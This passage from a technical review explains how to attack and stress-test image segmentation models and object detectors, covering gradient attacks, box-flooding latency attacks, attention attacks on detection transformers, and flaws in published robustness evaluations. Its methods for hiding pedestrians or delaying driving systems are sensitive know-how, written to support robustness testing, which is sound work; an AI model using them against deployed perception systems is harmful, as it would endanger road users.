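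SEA also reduces the perturbation budget in stages. Croce and colleagues found that PGD sometimes got stuck with every loss they tried, but a larger budget always lowered accuracy. Each SEA run therefore starts with 90 steps at twice the intended budget, continues with 90 at 1.5 times the budget and finishes with 120 at the intended budget. At each reduction, the attack projects the perturbation back into the smaller budget. SEA takes these steps with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

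SEA combines the three runs for pixel accuracy by taking the worst result for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others. SEA therefore starts with the run that has the lowest mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another run's result whenever that lowers the mIoU. It repeats this until no switch helps, usually after five to ten rounds.

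SEA's largest gains over SegPGD came on an adversarially trained UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 12. SEA reduced pixel accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, compared with 45.3% and 15.8% for SegPGD. The comparison favours SEA, though, because SEA used three runs of 300 steps while SegPGD used one, and SegPGD used only plain PGD as its optimizer.

### Controlling the weight directly

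Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, give all the single-loss attacks the same optimizer, the same shrinking budget and the same 300 steps. Their own attack uses the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has an adjustable parameter q:

$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, the pixel's pull changes from 1 − p_y to

$$p_y^{\,1-q}(1-p_y)$$

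For q below 1, a pixel influences the attack most when the network gives its correct class a probability of (1 − q)/(2 − q). That is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0, so a lower q directs the attack towards pixels that the network still labels correctly with some confidence. Matyasko and colleagues found that the best fixed q varied with the dataset, model, budget and metric. TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. The researchers chose this range on validation images and kept it for every test.

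The table applies each rule to the 100-pixel example, with fixed probabilities and 100 steps for attacks that have a schedule. SegPGD and TsallisPGD both start by focusing on correctly classified pixels and end close to ordinary cross-entropy, but TsallisPGD keeps that focus for much longer.

| Loss | Wrong pixels' share at the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (plain PGD) | 97% | 97% | 97% |
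| SegPGD | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| CosPGD | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TsallisPGD | 0.4% | 26% | 97% |

Reducing the influence of misclassified pixels on the attack doesn't always make it stronger, because misclassified pixels that have none can become correctly classified again. Results on the same robust UPerNet model show how much the choice of loss matters. The single-loss figures are from Matyasko and colleagues, and the SEA figures are from Croce and colleagues.

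| Attack | Accuracy, ε = 8 | mIoU, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 12 | mIoU, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.2% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 73.0% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 73.1% | 40.1% | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 74.0% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 73.8% | 40.4% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 72.8% | 39.0% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| SEA (three runs) | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

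At a budget of 12, replacing cross-entropy with any of the other losses lowers accuracy by at least 14 points. TsallisPGD improves on the best earlier single attack by only 0.8 points. It has the best average rank across the study's 21 settings, but not the best result in every one. For example, against one defended model on Cityscapes with a budget of 1, masked cross-entropy left 2.7% of pixels correctly classified, while TsallisPGD left 4.1%. SEA's clearest advantage is in mIoU, which none of the single losses in the table targets.

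The optimizer also affects how well an attack works. In Croce and colleagues' test, this model still classified 45.3% of pixels correctly under SegPGD with plain PGD, but only 35.9% with the better optimizer. That 9.4-point difference is more than half of SEA's reported 17.2-point lead over SegPGD. Agnihotri and colleagues also got 35.9% for SegPGD when they ran it inside SEA's code.

CosPGD did even worse in the original comparison, leaving 56.6% of pixels correctly classified. Croce and colleagues had no published code, so they wrote their own version, which converted the logits with a sigmoid instead of a softmax. When Agnihotri and colleagues ran both versions with the better optimizer, the sigmoid version left 47.4% of pixels correct and the softmax version left 34.6%. This is probably because a sigmoid converts each logit separately. If the true class has a logit of 3 and a wrong class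 has 6, both sigmoids are close to 1, and the misclassified pixel keeps a weight of about 0.69, compared with 0.05 with the softmax. Testers who reimplement an attack should check that it reproduces a published result before using it.

### How apparently robust models failed later tests

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2018) was one of the first large studies of the subject. It examined how robustness varies with a network's architecture and with multiscale processing, in which the network runs on the image at several sizes and combines the results. According to Gu and colleagues, the study found that standard segmentation models had some inherent robustness and that perturbations transferred poorly across scales and other image transformations.

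The attacks in that study were FGSM and PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Matyasko and colleagues say that such early work created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. The findings about scale may still help someone who has to attack a system without access to it, but they don't show how well a multiscale model resists an attacker who can compute gradients through every scale at once.

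In 2021, Xu, Zhao and Jia published DDC-AT, a defence that uses adversarial training with extra branches in the network, and reported that it made segmentation models more robust. Agnihotri and colleagues later found that the published attack code treated pixel values as lying between 0 and 1 when they ran from 0 to 255, so the reported scores under attack were wrong. The table shows what three groups found when they tested the defence on PASCAL VOC with the PSPNet network.

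| Attack | Steps | Budget | mIoU | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.0% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| BIM | 2 | 8 | 74.0% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| BIM | 10 | 8 | 26.9% | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| PGD | 100 | 8 | 10.5% | Gu and colleagues |
| SegPGD | 300 | 8 | 1.3% | Croce and colleagues |
| SEA | 900 | 8 | 0.0% | Croce and colleagues |
| SEA | 900 | 2 | 0.1% | Croce and colleagues |

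The defence fails at a quarter of the budget, although the two-step result alone makes it look nearly perfect. In the two-step test, each step moved a pixel by about 2.5, so the total change was only about 5 of the 8 allowed.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi et al., 2024) advises testers to use diverse attacks and to inspect how the damage is spread over images. The results above support using diverse attacks, and even variants of one attack can expose different weaknesses. In Matyasko and colleagues' tests on the robust UPerNet model with a budget of 12, the best fixed value of q left 31.5% of pixels correctly classified. Combining the runs for several values of q, as SEA combines its losses, lowered this to 27.2%.

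The spread of scores across images matters because models that fail in very different ways can have the same average. If an attack reduces average pixel accuracy to 50% over 100 street images, it may have ruined half of each image, or all of 50 images and none of the other 50. In the second case, a car would lose its whole view of the road in half of the scenes. The score for each image, or just the lowest and the median, shows the difference.

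Croce and colleagues report one such measure, the share of images on which an attack can't make the model misclassify 99% of the pixels. They tested the robust UPerNet model on 160 images with a budget of 32. ALMA prox, an existing attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation, failed on 77% of the images. Masked cross-entropy succeeded on all of them, with fewer steps. The ALMA prox result alone would have suggested that the model could withstand a very large perturbation on most images.

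### What adversarial training preserves

Adversarial training attacks the training images as the network learns and trains the network on the attacked images. With k attack steps per image, it takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Weaker attacks with fewer steps take less computation, but they seem to be less adequate for segmentation than for classification. Croce and colleagues note that 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with two attack steps are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. On PASCAL VOC, the same settings produced a segmentation model whose mIoU fell to 0.1% under attack at a budget of 4.

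Training for longer with more attack steps gave better results. So did PIR-AT, which starts from a backbone that has already been adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the mIoU under SEA of UPerNet models trained against perturbations with a budget of 4.

| Dataset | Attack steps and epochs | Starting backbone | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
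| PASCAL VOC | 2 steps, 50 epochs | Ordinary | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | 5 steps, 50 epochs | Ordinary | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% | 4.7% |
| PASCAL VOC | 5 steps, 300 epochs | Ordinary | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% | 5.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | 5 steps, 50 epochs | Robust | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| ADE20K | 5 steps, 128 epochs | Ordinary | 26.1% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| ADE20K | 5 steps, 128 epochs | Robust | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

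On PASCAL VOC, using the robust backbone gives about the same result as training six times as long. The model's clean mIoU is 77.2% without adversarial training, which lowers it by about two points. Under attacks at the budget used in training, the adversarially trained model keeps 86% of its clean score.

Robustness reduces clean performance only slightly on PASCAL VOC but substantially on ADE20K, although Croce and colleagues conclude that the reduction is small. On ADE20K, a UPerNet model without adversarial training reaches a clean mIoU of 41.1%, and the most robust version in the table scores almost a quarter lower. An attack with a budget of 4 then cuts the robust model's mIoU by nearly half. Its pixel accuracy falls much less, from 70.5% to 55.5%, which suggests that the attack affects large, common classes less than small or rare ones.

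SEA relies entirely on gradients. Some defences make gradients useless without removing the model's weakness, which is called gradient masking. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA could overestimate the robustness of models with such defences, but they think this is unlikely for adversarially trained models.

It's less clear whether training should use an attack designed for segmentation, and the number of attack steps appears to matter more than the loss. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on Cityscapes with three attack steps and tested it with 100 steps of PGD. Training with SegPGD gave an mIoU of 13.0%, and training with PGD gave 4.0%. With seven steps in training, the difference nearly disappeared, at 23.1% and 22.8%. Croce and colleagues tried their own losses in training and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

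Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, make a new case for a specialized attack. Their training method, EroSeg-AT, starts with the correctly labelled pixels that are easiest to change and spreads to more confident ones. At first the attack includes only right pixels with a confidence below a threshold τ of 0.8. At step t the threshold is

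$$\tau_t = 1-(1-0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}$$

It therefore rises to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the first three steps. The idea is that segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct local errors, so changing the vulnerable pixels first should weaken the support for their neighbours. The attack also weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

For DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC with seven attack steps in training, the results were:

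| Training | Clean mIoU | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| EroSeg-AT | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

EroSeg-AT improves on PGD training more on clean images (5.7 points) than under attack (1.5 points after 20 steps). Its clean mIoU is still about 5 points lower than with ordinary training here, and 8 to 10 points lower in the other three combinations of network and dataset. The study doesn't establish how robust the trained models are to a strong attack, because Song and colleagues tested them only with PGD of up to 20 steps and an older attack, CW. The score under PGD was still falling steeply at 20 steps.

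### Signs of a weak test

If a model's score keeps falling as the number of attack steps grows, the score is an upper limit on the model's robustness, and the true value may be far lower. Comparing models by such scores can even rank them in the wrong order. Gu and colleagues tested two PSPNet models on Cityscapes, one trained with three steps of PGD and the other with seven.

| PGD steps in the test | mIoU, three-step training | mIoU, seven-step training |
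|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| 20 | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| 40 | 9.3% | 23.9% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 22.8% |

The model with three-step training appears to be the more robust of the two when the attack runs for ten steps, but almost none of that robustness remains at 100 steps. The tester should keep doubling the number of steps until the score settles. For SEA on a robust model, going from 300 to 500 steps per run changed accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points.

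A plateau doesn't prove that the test is good either, since an attack can be stuck. Raising the budget helps check for this, because any model should fail once the perturbation is large enough. Under Croce and colleagues' version of CosPGD, the DDC-AT model classified 7.1% of pixels correctly at a budget of 2 and still classified 4.5% correctly at a budget of 8. When quadrupling the budget makes so little difference, the attack is probably at fault. SEA reduced the figure to 0.2% at a budget of 2.

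Multiplying the step size by the number of steps shows whether an attack can reach the edge of its budget. Song and colleagues list a setting of 0.001 that appears to be their step size, which is about 0.25 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. If their tests also used it, 20 steps could change a pixel by only about 5, while the budget was 8. That would help explain why the score of their PSPNet model with seven-step PGD training on PASCAL VOC fell from 28.4% at 10 steps to 18.0% at 20. In Gu and colleagues' tests, which used steps ten times as large, a similar model's score fell only from 21.8% to 19.4%.

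A model can also look more robust than it is when the score leaves out some pixels. Many segmentation benchmarks exclude background pixels, but an attacker can change them like any others, and a false pedestrian in the background could still make a car brake. Croce and colleagues therefore train and test with background as an extra class. On ADE20K, adding this class barely changed an ordinary model's clean score over the other 150 classes, which was 43.8% mIoU either way.

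Finally, a tester who wants the lowest pixel accuracy should count the wrong pixels after every attack step and save the image with the most. Many implementations instead save the image with the highest loss, but in segmentation that loss may come from a few pixels that are extremely wrong. Measuring the largest difference between the saved image and the original, on the 0 to 255 scale, would also expose an error like the one in the DDC-AT code.

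## Testing an object detector

A segmentation model gives each pixel one label, so an attacker only has to change that label. An object detector has many candidate boxes for each object, so an attack that hides a pedestrian has to suppress the reported box and every candidate that could replace it.

### Where an attack can act

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that works like Mask R-CNN without the masks. Its first stage scores boxes for how likely they are to contain any object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces them to a few hundred proposals. The second stage, called the head, classifies these proposals and corrects their coordinates, and then NMS runs again. An attacker can lower the proposal scores so that the head never examines a pedestrian, change the class scores, or shift the box coordinates away from the pedestrian.

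One-stage detectors such as YOLO, SSD and FCOS predict boxes directly at every position on a grid, without a proposal stage. They start from preset box shapes, called anchors, or from points. In a detector like YOLO, each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score and a probability for every class. The detector drops candidates with low confidence and runs non-maximum suppression (NMS) on the rest. An attack can therefore hide an object of any class by lowering the objectness score.

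Both designs produce duplicates because their training matches many predictions to the same object, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains. Detection transformers, which began with DETR, match each object to a single prediction and usually need no NMS. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The backbone's output becomes a sequence of tokens, one for each location on a coarse grid. An encoder updates the tokens by self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted average of information from the others. A decoder then reads the result with a fixed set of learned queries (300 in RT-DETR), and each query returns either one box with a class or "no object".

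| Point of attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLO | DETR | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or background | Proposal scores | Objectness score | "No object" score | Hides an object whatever its class |
| Class scores | For each proposal | For each candidate | For each query | Relabels or hides an object |
| Box coordinates | Predicted, then corrected | Predicted once | Predicted for each query | Moves a box off its object |
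| Attention | Absent | Absent in most versions | Encoder and decoder | Mixes up information from different places |
| Duplicate removal | Twice | Once in most versions | Absent | Lets false boxes through, or slows the detector |

### One surviving box is enough

Suppose a detector has five candidate boxes for one pedestrian. All have the right height and are 60 pixels wide, but they are shifted sideways by different amounts. The detector discards any box that scores below 0.5 and runs NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.5. The scores below are invented.

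| Box | Shift | IoU with the true box | Clean score | Attack on A | Attack on A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| B | 3 pixels right | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| C | 6 pixels left | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| D | 12 pixels right | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| E | 15 pixels left | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| **Reported box** | | | A | B | E |

In the clean image, the detector predicts five boxes for the pedestrian, A to E, and non-maximum suppression keeps only A. If an attack lowers only A's score, the detector reports B instead, which is three pixels away. Even if an attack eliminates the other four boxes, E remains. Its IoU with the true box is 0.60, so a benchmark with the usual threshold of 0.5 still counts the pedestrian as found.

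The example exaggerates how independent the boxes are. Boxes that overlap heavily cover much the same features, so an attack on A would normally lower B's score too. But a real detector may have hundreds of candidates around an object instead of five.

Changing a label can fail in the same way. Suppose the attack turns A into a bicycle with a score of 0.94 and leaves B to E as they were. Many detectors run NMS separately for each class, so they would report a bicycle and a person in almost the same place. If NMS runs on all classes together, it keeps the bicycle box and deletes the four person boxes, so changing one label is enough. A tester therefore needs to use the same NMS settings as the deployed system.

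### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie and colleagues designed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) to change the labels of all the relevant candidates at once. For a two-stage detector, it works as follows:

1. Run the proposal network with a looser NMS threshold, so that it keeps about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300.
2. Keep a proposal as a target if its IoU with a real object exceeds 0.1 and its score for that object's class also exceeds 0.1. If several objects qualify, use the one with the largest overlap.
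3. Choose a wrong label for each class at random. In one image, every "person" target might get the label "sheep".
4. Find the targets that the network still classifies correctly. Add up their gradients, in the direction that raises the wrong label's score and lowers the right one's.
5. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and add it to the image.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no target has its correct label, or for at most 150 steps.

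The loss that the attack lowers is

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\right]$$

Here tₙ is a target in the image X, lₙ is its correct label, l′ₙ is the wrong label chosen for it, and f is the network's raw score for a label. If the correct label is "person", with a score of 7, and the wrong one is "sheep", with a score of 2, the target adds 5 to the sum. DAG stops attacking that target once any other label, even "background", scores higher than "person", so it can hide some objects while relabelling others.

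The looser threshold in step 1 matters because the proposals change when the image does. NMS normally deletes proposals that overlap a better one with an IoU above 0.70. If two boxes of the same size are 60 pixels wide and differ only by a sideways shift, both are kept only if the shift is at least 11 pixels. Raising the threshold to 0.90 reduces that distance to about 3 pixels. Any new proposal on the attacked image is then likely to lie very close to a box that has already been attacked, and Xie and colleagues expected the wrong label to carry over to it. Their measurements support this, as mAP under attack fell steadily when they raised the threshold.

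The DAG experiments covered four versions of Faster R-CNN and used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. The control was the same perturbation with its rows and columns shuffled, which keeps its magnitude but destroys its pattern.

| Backbone | Training data | Clean mAP | Under DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.1% | 2.0% | 60.9% |
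| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.1% | 5.9% | 68.7% |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.1% | 3.4% | 72.0% |

DAG has no budget ε. In principle, 150 iterations could change a pixel by 75 on the 0 to 255 scale, but the attack usually stopped after 40 to 50, and the typical change per pixel was less than 1. This makes the results hard to compare with those at a fixed budget. The backbones are also long out of date.

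DAG still works on proposal-based detectors, the kind it was made for. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results in which DAG reduced another Faster R-CNN from 67.4% to 3.6% mAP. The one-stage detector SSD has no proposals for DAG to attack, so testers had to compute the perturbation on a different detector. That perturbation reduced SSD's mAP only from 76.1% to 64.0%, whereas an attack computed on SSD itself reduced it to 0.5%.

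### Flooding the detector with boxes

An attacker can also add candidate boxes instead of suppressing them. The filter before NMS normally removes the thousands of boxes that cover only background. If an attack raises their scores above the threshold, NMS has to process them all. This can cause false detections, a delay, or both.

The extra boxes produce false detections only if they survive NMS. An attack called Daedalus shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less. Two boxes 60 pixels wide with centres 15 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.60, so NMS deletes one of them at a threshold of 0.5. If both shrink to a width of 30 around the same centres, the IoU falls to 0.33 and both remain.

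The delay depends on how many boxes enter NMS, whether or not they survive. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. *Overload* notes that researchers long ignored this delay because it is negligible on a powerful graphics processor with clean images, though not on the small devices that many real systems use.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks, which aim to slow a model down. Phantom Sponges uses one universal perturbation to add boxes while preserving the real detections, so a drop in accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. *Overload* reported inference times up to ten times as long as normal. A later attack, Groundswell, raised the number of candidate boxes in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000. The number of possible pairs of candidates grew more than 30,000-fold,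 but the total time per image rose only by a factor of 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also missed most of the real objects, with recall down to 18%. A gentler version kept recall at 64% but raised the time per image to only 24.0 milliseconds.

An independent re-test, EVADE, casts doubt on how dangerous these attacks are in practice. According to Gu and colleagues, it ran four of them against 15 YOLO models. The attacks didn't carry over to other YOLO versions or sizes, and the universal perturbations stopped working on images from a different dataset. EVADE concluded that if NMS runs on a graphics processor, no attack can create enough boxes to cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues caution that EVADE timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and inferred the rest, rather than measuring each attack on each device.

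On an ordinary processor, the length of the delay depends on how many boxes the model can pass to NMS. YOLOv5 can pass 25,000, enough to cause a delay of two seconds, while YOLOv8 can pass only 8,000, which keeps the delay under half a second.

Limiting the number of boxes reduces the work of NMS only if the system applies the limit before NMS runs. EVADE's main remedy was to lower the maximum number of reported detections from 300 to 10, which cut the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. But the detector applies this limit after NMS has processed every candidate. A limit of 10 reported boxes would also drop real pedestrians in a crowded street.

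Detectors without NMS avoid this delay, but the boxes can slow down the next stage. Many driving systems pass detections to a tracker, which compares every new box with every object it is already following. *TrackFlood* (2026) found that flooding an NMS-free detector delayed the tracker in every model tested, while the detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal. When the tracker was ByteTrack, a common choice, a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 made the whole system take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, but it never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. In one test at a budget of 32, a system with another tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

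A test of attacks that slow a detector down should record the number of boxes before and after non-maximum suppression (NMS), recall on the real objects, and the whole system's running time on its own hardware.

### Attacking attention in a detection transformer

Jayasundara and colleagues attack the encoder's attention without using the detector's output in the loss. For each pair of tokens, the encoder computes a logit that determines how much one draws on the other:

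$$Z=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}(Z)$$

Q and K each contain one vector per token, computed from the token's features, and d is the dimension of these vectors. Row t of A holds the weights that token t assigns to all the tokens, which add up to 1. If a token on a pedestrian's leg assigns most of its weight to other parts of the same pedestrian, the encoder can represent the whole person.

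The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens that lie inside boxes with a score above 0.5. It then computes a corrupted version of each selected token's row of logits. PGD changes the image to reduce the mean squared difference between the real logits and the corrupted ones. The attack has a budget of 8 and takes ten steps of size 2.

The researchers tried four ways of corrupting a row. The table shows each one applied to an invented row of four logits, along with the measured mAP for two detectors on 5,000 images from the COCO dataset. The detectors are DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and DINO, a later detection transformer, with a large Swin backbone.

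| Target | Logits | Attention weights | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 83%, 11%, 4%, 2% | 42.1% | 56.8% |
| Make all logits equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% each | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Reverse the order | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 1%, 9%, 24%, 66% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Shuffle the logits | 1, 4, 0, 2 | 4%, 83%, 2%, 11% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Move the peak to the lowest logit, flatten the rest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2%, 2%, 2%, 95% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
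| Random noise, same budget | – | – | 39.9% | 56.2% |

The attack works on the logits because the softmax weakens the gradient. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the weights instead, DETR kept 8.0% mAP with equal targets, compared with 1.0% when they attacked the logits. They also tried attacking each of DETR's six encoder layers separately. Attacking the final layer, which feeds the decoder, worked best, and attacking all six together brought no improvement.

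DINO uses deformable attention, in which each token attends to only a few locations, computed from the token itself. The same four targets apply to this shorter list of weights. Alam and colleagues had already disrupted deformable attention in *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025), but with visible patches.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the attention itself is the weak point, since all four targets destroy detection. The experiments don't quite establish that. The perturbation enters through the image and passes through the backbone, so it also changes the features that the attention layers combine. Those changes may explain part of the drop.

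The attack's lead over earlier work is also smaller than the paper suggests. Its main rival is Yahn and colleagues' AFOG, a form of PGD that raises the class and box losses and learns which parts of the image to change most. AFOG also has two variants, a vanishing one that makes the detector report nothing and one that treats every low-scoring candidate as a real object. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with the general version, but Yahn and colleagues' results show that the vanishing variant is often much stronger. All the attacks in this table used ten steps and a budget of 8, and the attention attack used equal logits as its target.

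| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG, general | AFOG, vanishing | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
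| DINO, EVA | 62.1% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 11.6% |

The attention attack is clearly stronger on the two original DETR models, while the vanishing variant is stronger on all six DINO models. Reversing the order of the logits brings the attention attack to 1.4% on the Swin-L model, where it then beats the vanishing variant. Different groups ran the two attacks, so small gaps mean little, but a tester with a DINO-type detector has good reason to run both.

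The paper also argues that attacks built for convolutional detectors work poorly on transformers. Its evidence is older results in which DAG, even with a budget of 16, left DETR with 28.6% mAP and a Swin-based detector with 50.7%. But in those tests the attackers computed the perturbations on a different detector and then applied them to the transformer, so the results show only that such perturbations transfer poorly between the two kinds of detector. A loss on class scores and boxes could still work when the attacker computes its gradient on the transformer itself, and AFOG's success suggests that it does.

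### Adversarial training and the backbone

The detectors in the attention study and in Yahn and colleagues' tests had no defences. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, examined detectors with adversarial training, and began by re-testing published defences. One of them, AARD, had a reported AP of 41.5% under an attack on the class loss with a budget of 8. When Li and colleagues ran the released code and model and changed only the step size of PGD, from 8 to 2, the AP fell to 0.7%, lower than that of an undefended detector. AARD relied on a component that could recognize images attacked in large steps but not in a series of small ones.

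Earlier defences also started from a backbone with ordinary ImageNet training and used attacked images only when training the detector. Li and colleagues started from a robust ImageNet backbone, as PIR-AT does for segmentation. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, but gave the backbone a tenth of the usual learning rate to preserve its robustness. To save time, they used each gradient both to update the attack and to train the network. Full PGD training took 20 times as long and gave about the same robustness.

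The table gives their results for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8. AP uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Training | Clean AP | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% | 21.8% |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% | 34.4% |

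The robust backbone improves the score both on clean images and under attack. The last two rows also differ in optimizer and learning rate, but with both held fixed, the score under the class-loss attack still rises from 19.0% to 29.0%. The backbone can lose robustness during detector training. With a different optimizer and the full learning rate, the score was only 21.2%. Freezing the backbone's weights during detector training gave 30.0%, so most of the detector's robustness came from the backbone's training as a classifier.

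Li and colleagues then trained a detector from each family on COCO: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a detection transformer. Each cell gives the clean AP and the AP under an attack on the class loss with a budget of 4.

| Detector | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2% → 18.6% | 49.3% → 25.5% | 55.4% → 32.4% |
| FCOS | 35.6% → 17.7% | 46.6% → 25.2% | 53.8% → 31.7% |
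| DN-DETR | 44.8% → 18.4% | 49.1% → 27.7% | 52.0% → 32.0% |

Detectors that use proposals, a grid or queries differ by at most 2.5 points under attack when they share the same backbone. Replacing one robust backbone with a better one adds between 4 and 7 points, so for these models at least, the backbone matters more than the detector design.

The robust detectors are still far from safe. The ResNet-50 versions reach a clean AP of 61% to 62% without adversarial training. The robust versions score about 13 points lower on clean images, and attacks then remove nearly half of their remaining AP. The loss is greatest for small objects. In the ConvNeXt-T version of Faster R-CNN, small objects keep only 38% of their clean score under attack, compared with 61% for large ones, which is a concern for detecting distant pedestrians. Most of the added errors are missed objects and false detections on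 background.

These scores may also be too high. Some segmentation models' results had not settled after 20 steps of PGD. Li and colleagues also left out AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks for classifiers, because it was slow and partly specific to classification.

### Common faults in detector tests

Testers often attack only the boxes that the detector reports on the clean image. As the five-box example shows, a slightly shifted box can then remain and make the detector look robust. The attack should target every candidate box that overlaps the object and has more than a minimal score, and it should collect these boxes again as the image changes.

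Confining the perturbation to the reported box is a related mistake. For each detection, Navaratnarajah and colleagues looked for a minimal set of pixels that still produced it when they masked the rest of the image. In 62% of cases, this set extended beyond the box. Changing only the pixels outside the box sometimes removed a detection, such as that of a cake that filled most of the picture.

An attack can succeed at one score threshold and fail at another, so testing at a single threshold can be misleading. In the five-box example, the attack on A to D fails at a threshold of 0.5 but succeeds at 0.6, because E scores 0.56. Conversely, an attack that stops as soon as every score is below 0.5 may leave some boxes at 0.49, and a system with a threshold of 0.4 would still detect the pedestrian. It is safer to keep attacking after the object disappears and to report recall at several thresholds.

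The choice of loss can matter even more. The general version of AFOG cut the transformer DETA's mAP from 62.9% to 25.6%, while the vanishing variant cut it to 3.7%. In Li and colleagues' tests, an attack on the box loss alone left the most robust Faster R-CNN with 51.8%, nearly 20 points more than an attack on the class loss. For FCOS on COCO, however, attacking both losses together did slightly more damage than attacking the class loss alone.

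Results on one architecture are a poor guide to results on another, particularly when the attack is weak. Navaratnarajah and colleagues made simple changes, such as blurring or adding noise, to the decisive pixels inside the box. This removed 7.8% of YOLO's detections but only 0.1% of RT-DETR's. Gradient attacks reduce many transformers to a few per cent mAP, so the RT-DETR result does not show that transformers are robust. Anyone testing a detection transformer should compute the attack on that model or, if that isn't possible, on a similar one. Perturbations that Jayasundara and colleagues computed for DETR cut DINO from 49.2% to 12.2% when both models had a ResNet-50 backbone.

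## Testing a face detector

Most face detectors are object detectors with a single class, so an attacker again has to suppress every candidate box that could replace the reported one. Faces differ from other objects in how widely their sizes vary. Some detectors also pass each face through several networks in sequence.

### A single class and many sizes

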